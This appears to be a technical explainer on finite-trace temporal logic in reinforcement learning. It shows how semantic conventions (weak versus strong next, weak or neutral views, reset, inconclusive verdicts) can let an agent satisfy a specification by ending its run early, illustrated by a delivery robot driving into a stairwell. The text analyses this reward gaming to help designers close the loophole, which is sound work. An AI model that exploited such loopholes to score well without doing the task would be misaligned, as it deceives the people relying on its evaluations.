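# Ending the episode early to satisfy temporal logic specifications over finite traces

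## What is the loophole, and what must a reader know to follow it?

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about time, such as what a system must always avoid and what it must eventually do. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, researchers use temporal logic formulas to state a task, compute the reward or check a trained agent. Training runs are finite, and the agent can often influence when they end, such as by falling down a staircase or dying in a game. Under some ways of interpreting and scoring a formula, the agent scores better by ending the run than by doing the task. An early-termination exploit is behaviour that scores better under the stated specification because the run ended sooner, and that the designer did not intend.

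### From a run to a trace

Consider a delivery robot on one floor of an office building. It moves one square at a time and carries parcels to people who ask for them. The floor has an open stairwell, and if the robot drives into it, the robot falls and the run ends.

The usual model of such a setting is the Markov decision process. Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, gives a version with a finite set of states S (for the robot: where it is, what it carries, who is waiting), a finite set of actions A, a reward function r, a fixed number of steps H, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: it assigns probabilities to the actions available in each state. One run from a starting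 state to the end is an episode. The agent tries to learn a policy that makes the expected total reward as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, s₁) + r(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + r(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Many versions also discount later rewards, multiplying each by a factor that shrinks with time.

In Bacchiani's model every episode has the same length. Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues (2021), in *LTL2Action*, include a set of terminal states, and an episode stops when the agent reaches one of them. The stairwell is a terminal state. (A time limit from outside the task can also cut an episode off, which Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, a documentation page for a library of training environments, treats as a separate kind of ending.)

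Formulas do not mention squares or motor commands. They mention propositions, and a labelling function L connects the two by giving, for each state, the set of propositions true in it. Vaezipoor and colleagues liken it to a collection of event detectors. The robot has six:

- *hazard*: the robot is somewhere it must never be, such as on a wet floor
- *request*: someone asks for a parcel at this step
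- *delivered*: the robot hands a parcel over at this step
- *alarm*: the fire alarm is sounding
- *halt*: the robot is standing still with its motors off
- *dock*: the robot is at its charging station

A run's trace is the sequence of label sets it produces, one per step. A short, successful run might produce { }, {request}, { }, {delivered}, {dock}. A formula can refer to the environment only through labels, as Bacchiani points out, so an event without a label doesn't affect the verdict. Suppose for now that the designer thought of wet floors but forgot the stairs, so the stairwell has no label.

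### Always, eventually, until, next

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few words about time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). "Always" is written G, so G ¬hazard requires that the robot is never in a hazard. "Eventually" is F, so F dock requires the robot to reach its charging station, now or later. "Until" is U, so ¬dock U delivered requires the robot to make a delivery and to stay away from the dock until it has. "Next" is X, so G(alarm → X halt) requires the robot to be standing still one step after any step with the alarm on.

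The robot's main specification joins two clauses:

G ¬hazard ∧ G(request → F delivered)

The robot must never be in a hazard, and a delivery must follow every request. The robot has a pending obligation from the request until the delivery. The arrow is an ordinary "if … then", so the second clause adds no obligation at steps without a request.

That second clause has a long history. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, gave a formal basis to temporal reasoning, an existing way of proving programs correct. The classical approach to correctness covered only programs that read an input, compute and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover operating systems and real-time programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation". An operating system, in his example, is correct if it eventually grants each request that arrives. It is natural to study such software over endless runs.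 Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, assumed infinite computations for simplicity and treated a program that stops as repeating its last state, or a dummy event, forever. In reinforcement learning, *DeepLTL* (2024), a method for training agents on many LTL tasks, still defines those tasks over infinite trajectories.

Episodes end, however, and many researchers have moved to a finite version of the logic for that reason. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out the standard form, LTLf, which keeps the notation of LTL and changes only the traces. With n as the number of the last step, the operators have these meanings at step i:

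| Formula | In words | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds at every step from i to n |
| F p | eventually p | p holds at some step from i to n |
| p U q | p until q | q holds at some step j from i to n, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including j |
| X p | next p | there is a step i + 1, and p holds there |

(The "next" in the last row is the strong one; a weak "next" is true at the last step.)

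LTLf treats the finite trace as complete. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) object to this when someone is monitoring a system that keeps running, because the observer has seen only the beginning of an infinite behaviour. Some beginnings are enough to decide whether a formula holds. Once the robot has docked, F dock is true whatever follows, and once it has entered a hazard, G ¬hazard is false whatever follows. No beginning is enough to decide G(request → F delivered), because a later delivery can always satisfy an earlier request and a new request can always go unanswered. An episode that ends in the stairwell fits neither view well, because nothing follows it in the simulator, but the designer wrote the specification for a robot that would keep working.

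Software usually evaluates a formula with a monitor, a small machine that reads the trace one step at a time and tracks what the specification still requires. The monitor for G(request → F delivered) needs only two states, *clear* and *owing*. It starts in *clear*, moves to *owing* at a step labeled request but not delivered, and returns to *clear* at the next step labeled delivered. Otherwise it stays where it is. The formula is true if the trace ends in *clear* and false if it ends in *owing*. One delivery satisfies any number of earlier requests, because F delivered needs only one later step with that label. A designer who wants one parcel per person may overlook this. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that every LTLf formula translates into a deterministic finite automaton, a monitor with finitely many states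 and exactly one move from each state for each input. Vaezipoor and colleagues instead track the remaining requirements by progression, rewriting the formula after every step to keep only the unfinished part. Either way, the agent can take the monitor's state as part of its observation, and it then needs no other memory of the run to know what the specification still requires.

### Four runs of the robot

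Here is how four short runs evaluate under ordinary LTLf. In the two runs with a fall, the empty label set at the end represents the stairwell.

| Run | Trace | G ¬hazard | G(request → F delivered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good service | { }, {request}, { }, {delivered}, {dock} | true | true |
| Delivery across a wet floor | { }, {request}, {hazard}, {delivered} | false | true |
| Fall with a parcel owed | { }, {request}, { } | true | false |
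| Fall before any request | { }, { } | true | true |

In ordinary LTLf, the end of the trace is the deadline for an "eventually", so the loophole is not that the robot can escape one by ending the run. De Giacomo and Vardi's definition of F delivered requires delivered to hold at some step, no later than the last one. They single out formulas of the shape G(request → F delivered) as keeping an interesting meaning on finite traces. If the robot falls before delivering a requested parcel, it has violated its specification.

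If the robot instead falls before any request, the run satisfies both clauses, since there was no hazard and nobody had asked for anything. Manna and Pnueli describe an older, similar fault. A specification for programs that share a resource requires that no two of them use it at once, and a useless system in which no program ever gets the resource meets that requirement. Their remedy is to add a requirement that something good eventually happens. The robot's designer did add one, but it applies only after a request, and the robot fell down the stairs before anyone made one.

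The robot can escape a pending obligation only if some convention is added to the logic. That convention may be in the verdict, if the evaluator counts an undecided formula as true; in the scoring, if unfinished runs are left out of the statistics; or in the reward, as in *LTL2Action*. *LTL2Action* gives a reward of +1 when progression reduces the formula to true, −1 when it reduces the formula to false and 0 otherwise, and the episode also ends if the agent reaches a terminal state. Under that rule, the robot's specification never reduces to true, because a hazard could still occur later, and an undelivered parcel never reduces it to false, because a delivery could still occur later. Falling down the stairwell with a parcel undelivered therefore earns 0, the same as a faultless day's work, while delivering across a wet floor earns −1. If the only way to the customer is over the wet floor,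 the fall earns as much as refusing to move and more than delivering. *LTL2Action* acknowledges that formulas which no finite run can verify or falsify give the agent no meaningful reward signal, and it does not propose the rule for specifications like the robot's.

### The three conditions

Ending the run pays only if three conditions hold together:

1. The agent can influence when the run ends.
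2. The verdict or reward on the shortened run is at least as good as on the run it replaces.
3. Nothing else makes ending costly.

An agent can control when an episode ends even in a very simple environment. *DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks for learning algorithms, includes an environment with three states, in which the agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out or step into the third and finish at once. Bacchiani's episodes have a fixed length, so an agent there has to avoid an obligation in some other way, and sometimes it does. In a version of the Taxi benchmark, a maintenance warning obliges the taxi to visit a certain location. The policies learned under all three of Bacchiani's reward schemes never entered the situation that triggers the warning, so they satisfied the clause vacuously, without having to act on it. Vacuous satisfaction is therefore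 not enough to show an early-termination exploit; somebody also has to check that the specification was satisfied because the episode ended early.

A policy that ends its run early can have a higher satisfaction probability, which is the chance that a run of the policy produces a trace that satisfies the specification. Suppose that 20 requests arrive in a day, and that a careful robot avoids every hazard and answers each request with probability 0.95, independently of the others. If an unanswered request stays unanswered, the chance of a perfect day is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. A robot that starts beside the stairwell and drives in before the first request has a satisfaction probability of 1. If the only reward is given at the end for a satisfying trace, which Bacchiani calls sparse acceptance, maximising reward is the same as maximising this probability, so no policy can do better than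 driving into the stairwell. A robot that never failed a customer would only earn the same reward, so the learner would have no reason to prefer the useful policy.

Ordinary numerical rewards can also determine whether ending an episode early is optimal, with no formula involved. *DERAIL*'s three-state task has one version that gives a reward of +1 at every step and another that gives −1, and leaving early is right only in the second. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reaches the same conclusion for idealised general agents, which seek death if rewards are negative and avoid it if they are positive. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) notes that a game-playing agent with negative rewards will try to finish as quickly as possible, whereas +1 for every step alive is enough to produce high scores in some games, including Breakout. None of these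 works uses temporal logic, but they are relevant because a learner responds to the rewards it receives, whether a person wrote them by hand or a monitor computed them from a formula.

The loophole often closes because ending the episode forfeits later reward, sometimes without the designer intending it. *DeepMimic* (2018), which trains simulated characters to imitate recorded movements, ends an episode when the character falls and gives it zero reward for the remaining time. The method does this deliberately to discourage falling. A monitor can have the same effect. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) describes a construction that gives a reward of 1 at each step on which the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 at every other step. The delivery robot would then receive 1 at every step on which it owed no parcel, until it first entered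 a hazard, and nothing after that. Falling on the second step would forfeit the rest of the day's reward, although the same formula made that fall optimal when the only reward came at the end.

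## How is an unfinished obligation judged when the trace stops?

If a robot falls before making a required delivery, ending the trace, ordinary LTLf counts the run as a violation. Engineers who simulate circuits often count such a run as satisfying the specification, and people who monitor running systems often withhold a verdict. The conventions differ in how they evaluate formulas that refer to a step beyond the end of the trace.

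### Where the end of the trace enters a formula

De Giacomo and Vardi define truth in LTLf directly for propositions, ¬, ∧, X and U. A proposition is true at a step if the label set of that step contains it, and ¬ and ∧ have their usual meanings. X and U work as in the earlier table of operators, with any formulas φ and ψ in place of p and q. F φ ("eventually") is short for true U φ, and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F ¬φ. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The last step n therefore matters only in the definitions of X and U. X φ at step i requires a later step (i < n), and φ U ψ requires ψ to be true at some step j within the trace (j ≤ n).

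De Giacomo and Vardi also define a formula, Last, that is true at step n and nowhere else. It is short for ¬X true. Since "true" holds at every step, X true means only that a next step exists, and Last means that none does. A designer can thus refer to the end of a run without adding a proposition for it. F(Last ∧ dock), for example, requires the robot to finish at its charging station. (On finite traces G F dock means the same, although on infinite ones it requires the robot to return to the dock again and again.)

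### Two kinds of next

On an infinite trace, "it is not the case that the robot halts next" and "next, the robot does not halt" are the same statement. At the last step of a finite trace they differ. X halt is false there because no next step exists, and X ¬halt is false for the same reason. So ¬X halt is true while X ¬halt is false. As Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, point out, the old equivalence could survive only if true equalled false. (Repeating the last state forever avoids the problem, because every step then has a successor.)

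The usual solution is to have two next operators. Strong next is the X used so far. Weak next, WX p, is short for ¬X ¬p and means "if there is a next step, p holds there". *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025), a library for the proof-checking language Lean, gives an equivalent form: either p holds at the next step, or there is no next step. The two operators agree at every step but the last, where strong next is false and weak next is true whatever formula follows.

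Papers differ on whether the unmarked "next" operator is strong or weak. It is strong in De Giacomo and Vardi's notation. In *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025), the unmarked X is weak, and the strong operator carries an exclamation mark. A designer who copies G(alarm → X halt) from one tool into another may therefore change its verdict, but only on runs that end with the alarm sounding. Tests that include no such runs would not reveal the mistake.

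Both operators are already at work inside "always" and "eventually". On an infinite trace, each of these can be unfolded into a condition on the present step and a condition on the next:

F p ≡ p ∨ X F p

G p ≡ p ∧ X G p

On a finite trace the second line fails. X G p is false at the last step, so the right-hand side would be false there even if p had held throughout. Bauer and colleagues keep strong next for "eventually" and use weak next for "always":

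F p ≡ p ∨ X F p

G p ≡ p ∧ WX G p

At the last step, X F p is false and WX G p is true, so F p and G p are each true there exactly when p is. "Eventually p" therefore fails if p has not held by the end of the trace, while "always p" is satisfied if p has held at every step.

The robot's delivery clause, G(request → F delivered), requires every request to be met by a delivery at the same step or later. Suppose a request arrives and the robot does not deliver at that step. Two conditions then remain: X F delivered for the existing request, and WX G(request → F delivered) for future requests. If the trace stops there, the first is false because strong next (X) requires another step, and the second is true because weak next (WX) holds when there isn't one. The run therefore violates the clause because of the undelivered parcel.

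"Until" unfolds through strong next as well. It has a weaker relative, written W, that unfolds through weak next, and Campbell and Greenberg (2021), in *Injecting Finiteness to Prove Completeness for Finite Linear Temporal Logic*, use it as a basic operator:

p W q ≡ q ∨ (p ∧ WX(p W q))

The formula `p W q` is true if `p` holds until `q` does, or if `p` holds to the end of the trace. A robot that neither delivers nor docks violates `¬dock U delivered` but satisfies `¬dock W delivered`.

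### An alarm on the last step

When the alarm comes at the last step, the truth of G(alarm → X halt) depends on whether X is strong or weak next. Suppose the fire alarm starts at the step when the robot lands in the stairwell, so that the trace is { }, {alarm}. At step 0 the alarm is off, so the implication is true. At step 1 the alarm is on, and X halt refers to step 2, which does not exist. The formula is therefore false with strong next and true with weak next.

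Neither strong next nor weak next is right in general, because the trace does not record why it stopped. If a time limit ended the run just as the alarm began, the robot fails under strong next despite having had no chance to respond. Under weak next, it passes even if it ended the run itself and so made its duty impossible. If the software records no label set for the fall, a robot that hears the alarm can satisfy the weak version by driving straight over the edge of the stairwell, because the trace then ends in {alarm}. If the software records an empty label set for the fall, the trace is { }, {alarm}, { }, and both versions are false because the robot was not halted at step 2.

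Using strong next everywhere, as a cautious designer might, makes some specifications impossible to satisfy. Campbell and Greenberg derive all valid LTLf formulas from a short list of axioms, two of which concern the end of the trace. One is F Last, which means that the trace eventually ends. The other is Last → ¬X φ for every φ, which means that strong next fails at the last step. The formula G(X p) requires X p at every step, including the last. The first axiom guarantees a last step and the second makes X p false there, so no finite trace satisfies G(X p), even if p is the formula "true".

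On infinite traces, G(X ¬hazard) requires avoiding hazards at every step after the first. If a designer reuses it in LTLf with strong next and gives reward only at the end of a satisfying trace, every policy gets zero reward. G(WX ¬hazard) keeps the intended meaning. The alarm formula is less of a problem because its strong next matters only when the alarm is on, but satisfying it still requires the alarm to be off at the last step, which the robot may not control. A designer has to choose between strong and weak next separately for each obligation.

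### Weak, neutral and strong views

*Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) makes the choice of how to judge an unfinished obligation part of the evaluation and leaves the formula unchanged. A truncated path is a finite run that may have stopped before the system was finished. A run is maximal if it is infinite or its last state has no successor in the model. The traditional finite semantics is meant for finite runs that are maximal. A circuit simulation that an engineer stops after a thousand clock cycles is truncated, because the circuit could have continued.

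When a run stops too early to settle a formula, somebody has to decide what to return. No delivery so far leaves F delivered in doubt, and no hazard so far leaves G ¬hazard in doubt. Eisner and colleagues distinguish three policies:

- The weak view returns true when there is doubt. A formula holds weakly if "nothing has yet gone wrong" with it.
- The strong view returns false when there is doubt. A formula holds strongly if everything needed to establish it has already happened.
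- The neutral view is ordinary LTLf. It requires as much evidence as one can reasonably expect from a finite run: a delivery for F delivered, since a finite run can contain one, and only the absence of hazards so far for G ¬hazard, since no finite run can show more.

To make this exact, they evaluate formulas under the weak and strong views on the empty trace, which is what remains after the last step. The definitions for a trace w are as follows.

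| Formula | Holds weakly if | Holds neutrally if | Holds strongly if |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | w is empty, or its first label set contains p | the first label set contains p | w is not empty, and its first label set contains p |
| ¬φ | φ does not hold strongly | φ does not hold neutrally | φ does not hold weakly |
| φ ∧ ψ | both hold weakly | both hold neutrally | both hold strongly |
| X φ | φ holds weakly on w without its first step | w has a second step, and φ holds neutrally from there | φ holds strongly on w without its first step |
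| φ U ψ | ψ holds weakly at some point, possibly past the end, and φ holds weakly at every earlier point | ψ holds neutrally at some step of w, and φ holds neutrally at every earlier step | ψ holds strongly at some point, and φ holds strongly at every earlier point |

The empty trace satisfies every formula weakly and none strongly, which determines how "eventually" (F) and "always" (G) are judged on finite traces. For example, F delivered holds weakly on the one-step trace {request} because the empty trace past the end satisfies delivered weakly. The same argument works for every formula p, so F p holds weakly on every finite trace. G p never holds strongly on a finite trace because it requires p at every point, including the point past the end, where no formula holds strongly.

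Negation switches between the weak and strong views, so a formula and its negation can both hold weakly, and both can fail to hold strongly. On {request}, this happens with F delivered and ¬F delivered. Strong and weak next differ only in the neutral view. In the weak view both operators behave like weak next, and in the strong view both behave like strong next, so rewriting the alarm formula with the other operator changes nothing in either view.

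Under the weak view, F delivered holds at every step, so G(request → F delivered) holds on every finite trace, including a full day on which the delivery robot ignores every customer. The specification reduces to G ¬hazard. The robot wouldn't need the stairwell to escape its deliveries, since it could stand still until evening. Falling early would improve its score only by removing the risk of a hazard later in the day.

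By Eisner and colleagues' strength theorem, a formula that holds strongly on a non-empty trace also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly. On infinite traces, all three views coincide with standard LTL, so the choice between them matters only for finite traces.

The prefix/extension theorem concerns what happens when a run becomes shorter or longer:

- A formula holds weakly on a trace exactly when it holds weakly on every beginning of that trace.
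- A formula holds strongly on a trace exactly when it holds strongly on every extension of that trace.

Under the weak view, a run that satisfies any LTL formula still satisfies it when cut short, and a run that violates the formula can satisfy it if cut before the violation. So if any run weakly satisfies a specification, a run that stops after the same first step does too. An agent that can stop there, and is rewarded only for weak satisfaction at the end, gains nothing by continuing.

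The strong view gives the opposite guarantee. A formula that holds on a short run still holds if the run continues, so the agent gains nothing by stopping. But G ¬hazard never holds strongly on a finite trace, so every policy for the delivery robot would fail. In *Temporal Logic Made Practical*, a later account of temporal logic in the hardware industry, Eisner and Fisman remark that most formulas fail under the strong view on finite traces. They see the strong view mainly as the dual that the weak view needs to handle negation.

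The neutral view gives neither guarantee. As a run goes on, F dock can change from false to true, and G ¬hazard can change from true to false. The delivery clause can change repeatedly, becoming false with each new request and true again with each delivery. Whether stopping early helps therefore depends on the formula and on when the run stops.

### Short tests and reset buttons

Eisner and colleagues had a good reason for the weak view, though it looks reckless when an agent can end its own run. An engineer may run a test until the correct output has appeared, and any obligation still open at the end is then a real failure. Other tests have no natural length. A checker that watches for errors on a data bus during another test stops whenever that test stops. A request still unanswered at that moment "is the fault of the test", and reporting an error would send the engineer looking for a bug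 that may not exist.

The engineer could avoid the false alarm by rewriting the formula, replacing U with W. Eisner and Fisman's example is the requirement that every request receive a grant, and that the request signal stay on until it does:

G(request → X[request U grant])

If W replaces U, a run passes even if it stops between a request and its grant. But the formula is supposed to describe the circuit, which has not changed. They prefer to keep one formula and evaluate it neutrally for the first kind of test and weakly for the second. They explain that the choice of view depends on the verification method, not on the design being verified.

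That last condition fails in reinforcement learning when the policy can end the run. Excusing an unfinished obligation is fair if the length of the run has nothing to do with the behaviour under test. But a robot that drives into a stairwell ends the run through its own behaviour, and the evaluator would be excusing it for something it did. The original argument still holds for runs cut short by an outside time limit.

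Hardware designers also need a way to cancel obligations on purpose. When a chip's reset signal comes on, all outstanding requirements lapse, and checking starts afresh once the signal goes off. In an example from Eisner and Fisman, the formula G(p → XXX q) requires q three steps after every p. Suppose p occurs at step 1, the reset comes at step 2, and q never occurs. The obligation was due at step 4, but the designer wants the run to pass because nothing had gone wrong before the reset. A weak until does not achieve this. The formula (p → XXX q) W reset is false on the same run, because the obligation from step 1 still applies after the reset and is unmet at step 4.

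They therefore add a reset operator. Under ordinary evaluation, φ RESET b holds if φ holds on the whole trace, or if b is true at some step and the part of the trace before that step satisfies φ weakly. A reset thus truncates the trace and applies the weak view to what came before. Suppose the robot's designer labeled the stairwell *fall* and wrote the delivery clause as G(request → F delivered) RESET fall. A fall would then cancel every delivery still owed. Canceling old obligations makes sense for a chip that restarts and resumes work, but the robot does not resume work after a fall.

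Under the weak view, a run can pass even if its unfinished obligation could never be met. Suppose a faulty specification requires every request to be followed by a later step that is both delivered and not delivered. If a request arrives and a reset follows one step later, the run passes under the reset rule. Under what Eisner and colleagues call the abort semantics, the run passes only if some continuation could have satisfied the formula, and here none could. Checking a model against LTL with the reset operator is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL alone, but Eisner and Fisman report that the complexity with the abort rule is non-elementary, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it.

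### Verdicts that can stay open

*Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) defines LTL₃, a three-valued semantics for monitoring a system while it is still running. The monitor reports true if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, false if every continuation violates it, and inconclusive otherwise. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) interprets "inconclusive" more as a sign that neither true nor false applies yet than as a third truth value.

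A hazard violates G ¬hazard and a docking satisfies F dock, but for G(request → F delivered) the monitor always reports inconclusive. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), the longer version of their paper, Bauer and colleagues use a formula of this shape as their example and call the result "quite ugly" because such requirements are common in practice. According to *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (2020), a wide range of formulas likewise remain undetermined on every finite prefix of a run.

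An inconclusive verdict is accurate, but a designer who turns verdicts into rewards must still assign it a number. Counting it as success largely restores the weak view, and counting it as failure largely restores the strong view. The *LTL2Action* rule gives it a reward of 0, halfway between the rewards for success and failure.

Bauer and colleagues split the inconclusive verdict into "presumably true" and "presumably false". They wanted a semantics that meets four conditions: (1) strong next implies that a next state exists, (2) a formula and its negation get complementary verdicts, (3) the monitor never gives a final verdict while a continuation of the run could still change it, and (4) it gives a final verdict as soon as no continuation could. None of the logics they reviewed met all four. The weak view breaks the second condition, as F delivered and its negation showed. Ordinary LTLf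 breaks the third when applied to an unfinished run, because it returns plain false for F delivered while a delivery is still possible.

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, adapt the four verdicts to runs that will end at some unknown time, such as the handling of an insurance claim. Here all continuations are finite:

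- Temporarily true: the trace satisfies the formula, and some continuation violates it.
- Temporarily false: the trace violates the formula, and some continuation satisfies it.
- Permanently true: the trace satisfies the formula, and so does every continuation.
- Permanently false: the trace violates the formula, and so does every continuation.

Exactly one of these applies at each step. For the delivery clause, the monitor's state *clear* corresponds to temporarily true and *owing* to temporarily false. When the run ends, no continuations remain, so the current LTLf verdict becomes final. A fall therefore makes the violation permanent if the robot is owing, and makes the success permanent if no request has come yet, even though the robot might have failed to answer a later request. De Giacomo and colleagues work on business processes, where people expect each case to reach one of the foreseen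 endings, whereas the robot's designer did not foresee that a run could end in the stairwell.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) describes a system that checks the sequence of software tools a language-model agent calls, and it similarly switches conventions at the end of the run. One of its example rules, G(search → F cite), requires a citation after every search. During the run, the software checks each proposed call before executing it and flags only definite violations. Because the agent may still supply a missing citation, the software doesn't judge rules of this kind until the run ends. It then computes a compliance score, which is 1 minus the weighted share of violated rules and makes up half of the reward in the fine-tuning experiments. An agent that stops after a search without adding the citation therefore violates the rule. It could satisfy this rule by stopping before any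 search, but the full rule sets also specify how often it must call particular tools.

### Five formulas under the three views

The table shows the verdicts of the weak, neutral and strong views, in that order, for the robot's four earlier runs and the run that ends with the alarm. T means true and F means false. By the strength theorem, only the patterns T T T, T T F, T F F and F F F can occur. The weak view returns true in 24 of the 25 cases, all except the one in which the robot entered a hazard. The strong view returns true in three, each involving a completed delivery or docking. The neutral view returns true in 15. It gives different verdicts on the delivery clause for the two falls, but for the fall before any request it returns false only on the two formulas that require something to happen whether or not a customer asks. The alarm formula uses strong next; with weak next, its entry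 in the last row would be T T F.

| Run | F dock | G ¬hazard | G(request → F delivered) | ¬dock U delivered | G(alarm → X halt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good service: { }, {request}, { }, {delivered}, {dock} | T T T | T T F | T T F | T T T | T T F |
| Delivery across a wet floor: { }, {request}, {hazard}, {delivered} | T F F | F F F | T T F | T T T | T T F |
| Fall with a parcel owed: { }, {request}, { } | T F F | T T F | T F F | T F F | T T F |
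| Fall before any request: { }, { } | T F F | T T F | T T F | T F F | T T F |
| Alarm on the last step: { }, {alarm} | T F F | T T F | T T F | T F F | T F F |

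## Which specifications can be satisfied by stopping?

Under ordinary LTLf, a robot that falls down the stairs before docking fails F dock but still satisfies G ¬hazard. A formula's operators often determine in advance how ending a run sooner can affect the result. Stopping sooner can never turn success into failure for formulas such as G ¬hazard, or failure into success for formulas such as F dock. The robot's specification combines both kinds, so whether a run satisfies it depends on when the run ends.

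### Moving negation inward

Negation reverses the effect of shortening a run. For example, ¬F hazard contains "eventually" (F) but is equivalent to G ¬hazard. Before classifying a formula by its operators, a designer therefore has to rewrite it in negation normal form, where ¬ appears only directly before propositions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2014) use this form in *LTLf Satisfiability Checking* with six connectives: "and", "or", strong next (X), weak next (WX), until and release. Weak next is needed because ¬X p becomes WX ¬p.

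Similarly, negating an until gives a release, written R, so ¬(p U q) becomes ¬p R ¬q. The formula p R q is true if q holds at every step to the end of the trace, or if q holds up to and including some step at which p holds. For example, delivered R ¬dock requires the robot to stay away from its dock until it has made a delivery, or for the whole run if it never makes one. "Always q" can be written as false R q, and the weak until p W q as q R (p ∨ q). An implication becomes an "or", so the delivery clause becomes G(¬request ∨ F delivered).

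### Formulas that shortening cannot hurt

A formula in this form that uses only "and", "or", weak next and release is prefix-closed, meaning that if it holds on a trace, it holds on every non-empty beginning of that trace. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki, 2022) proves this for a richer logic that can also refer to individual objects. The proof works by induction, starting from the smallest parts of the formula, and shows that a formula that holds at step i still holds there if the trace is cut short but keeps step i.

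- **p or ¬p.** The label set at step i has not changed, so the verdict has not either.
- **φ ∧ ψ, φ ∨ ψ.** Whichever parts held before the cut still hold, and so does the combination.
- **WX φ.** If step i is now the last step, the formula is true automatically. Otherwise step i + 1 survives, and φ still holds there.
- **φ R ψ.** If ψ held to the end of the long trace, it holds to the end of the short one. If ψ held up to and including a step at which φ held, that step may survive, and then nothing changes. If the cut removes it, ψ holds at every step that remains, which also makes the release true.

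### Formulas that shortening cannot help

Formulas that use only "and", "or", strong next and until are extension-closed, meaning that once true of a trace, they stay true however it continues. The proof is by induction on the formula. Suppose a formula holds at step i and the trace then grows. A proposition still holds because step i hasn't changed, and an "and" or "or" formula still holds because the parts that made it true do. If X φ held, then φ held at step i + 1, and by induction it still does. If φ U ψ held, then ψ held at some step j and φ at every step from i up to j. By induction, φ and ψ still hold at those steps, so φ U ψ still holds at step i.

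So if such a formula is false on a run, it is also false on that run cut short at any point. F dock and ¬dock U delivered are examples, as is any formula that only lists tasks to complete.

The two kinds of next have to stay on their own sides. Cimatti, Geatti and colleagues (2022), in *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, show how much a single misplaced operator lets in:

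F φ ≡ φ R (φ ∨ X true)

G φ ≡ φ U (φ ∧ WX false)

In the first line, X true is false at the last step, so φ must hold there if it has not held before. Release with strong next can therefore express "eventually", and in fact all of LTLf. On infinite traces, strong and weak next coincide, and the usual syntactic fragment for safety properties allows both. A checker that uses that fragment unchanged on finite traces would accept formulas that mean "eventually" as pure safety. This matters to people who sort specifications automatically. For example, Adalat and Belardinelli use a fragment called safe-LTLf to recognise from a formula's syntax that it is purely a safety objective.

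Cimatti and colleagues also prove the converse. Every prefix-closed property that LTLf can express has a formula with release and weak next but no strong next, and every extension-closed one has a formula with until and strong next but no weak next. A designer may still have to find that formula. For example, X halt ∨ WX false contains a strong next, but it is equivalent to WX halt, which is prefix-closed.

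The way a tool reads a formula can also make it prefix-closed, whatever its operators. *Act for Your Duties but Maintain Your Rights* (2023) uses a notion of satisfaction "on all prefixes", under which a trace passes only if every non-empty beginning of it satisfies the formula. The notion is useful for stating safety properties in LTLf, and every safety property expressible in first-order logic has an LTLf formula under this reading. But a shorter trace has fewer beginnings to check, so cutting never hurts. It also changes what ordinary formulas demand. F dock would require the robot to be at its dock at the very first step, and the delivery clause would require a delivery at the same step as each request. (The opposite rule, that one satisfying prefix suffices, makes every formula extension-closed.)

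### From traces to satisfaction probabilities

Prefix closure is a fact about single traces, but it carries over to policies. Let π be any policy, and let π′ be a policy that copies π up to some moment and then ends the run. The moment may depend on what has happened so far. Now imagine both policies facing the same chance events, so that each run of π′ is a beginning of the matching run of π. If φ is prefix-closed, then φ holds on the short run whenever it holds on the long one. Writing P_sat(π, φ) for the satisfaction probability,

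P_sat(π′, φ) ≥ P_sat(π, φ)

The gain equals the probability that φ holds when π′ stops but would fail by the time π finished. The gain is zero for a policy that never violates φ. The argument assumes that stopping adds no label set to the trace. If stopping adds one, as a fall might, the new set must not violate the formula. For G ¬hazard, any set without *hazard* satisfies this condition.

Suppose the robot has a 1 percent chance of entering a hazard at each step, independently of earlier steps. The probability of satisfying G ¬hazard over n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which is 99 percent if the run ends after one step, about 90 percent after ten, and about 37 percent after a hundred. The robot can reach 99 percent by stopping after one step, but to reach it over a hundred steps, it would have to cut its risk per step a hundredfold, to about one in ten thousand.

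For an extension-closed formula the inequality is reversed, so stopping earlier never raises the probability of satisfying it. If the robot has a 1 percent chance per step of coming across its dock, it satisfies F dock with probability 1 percent after one step and 63 percent after a hundred.

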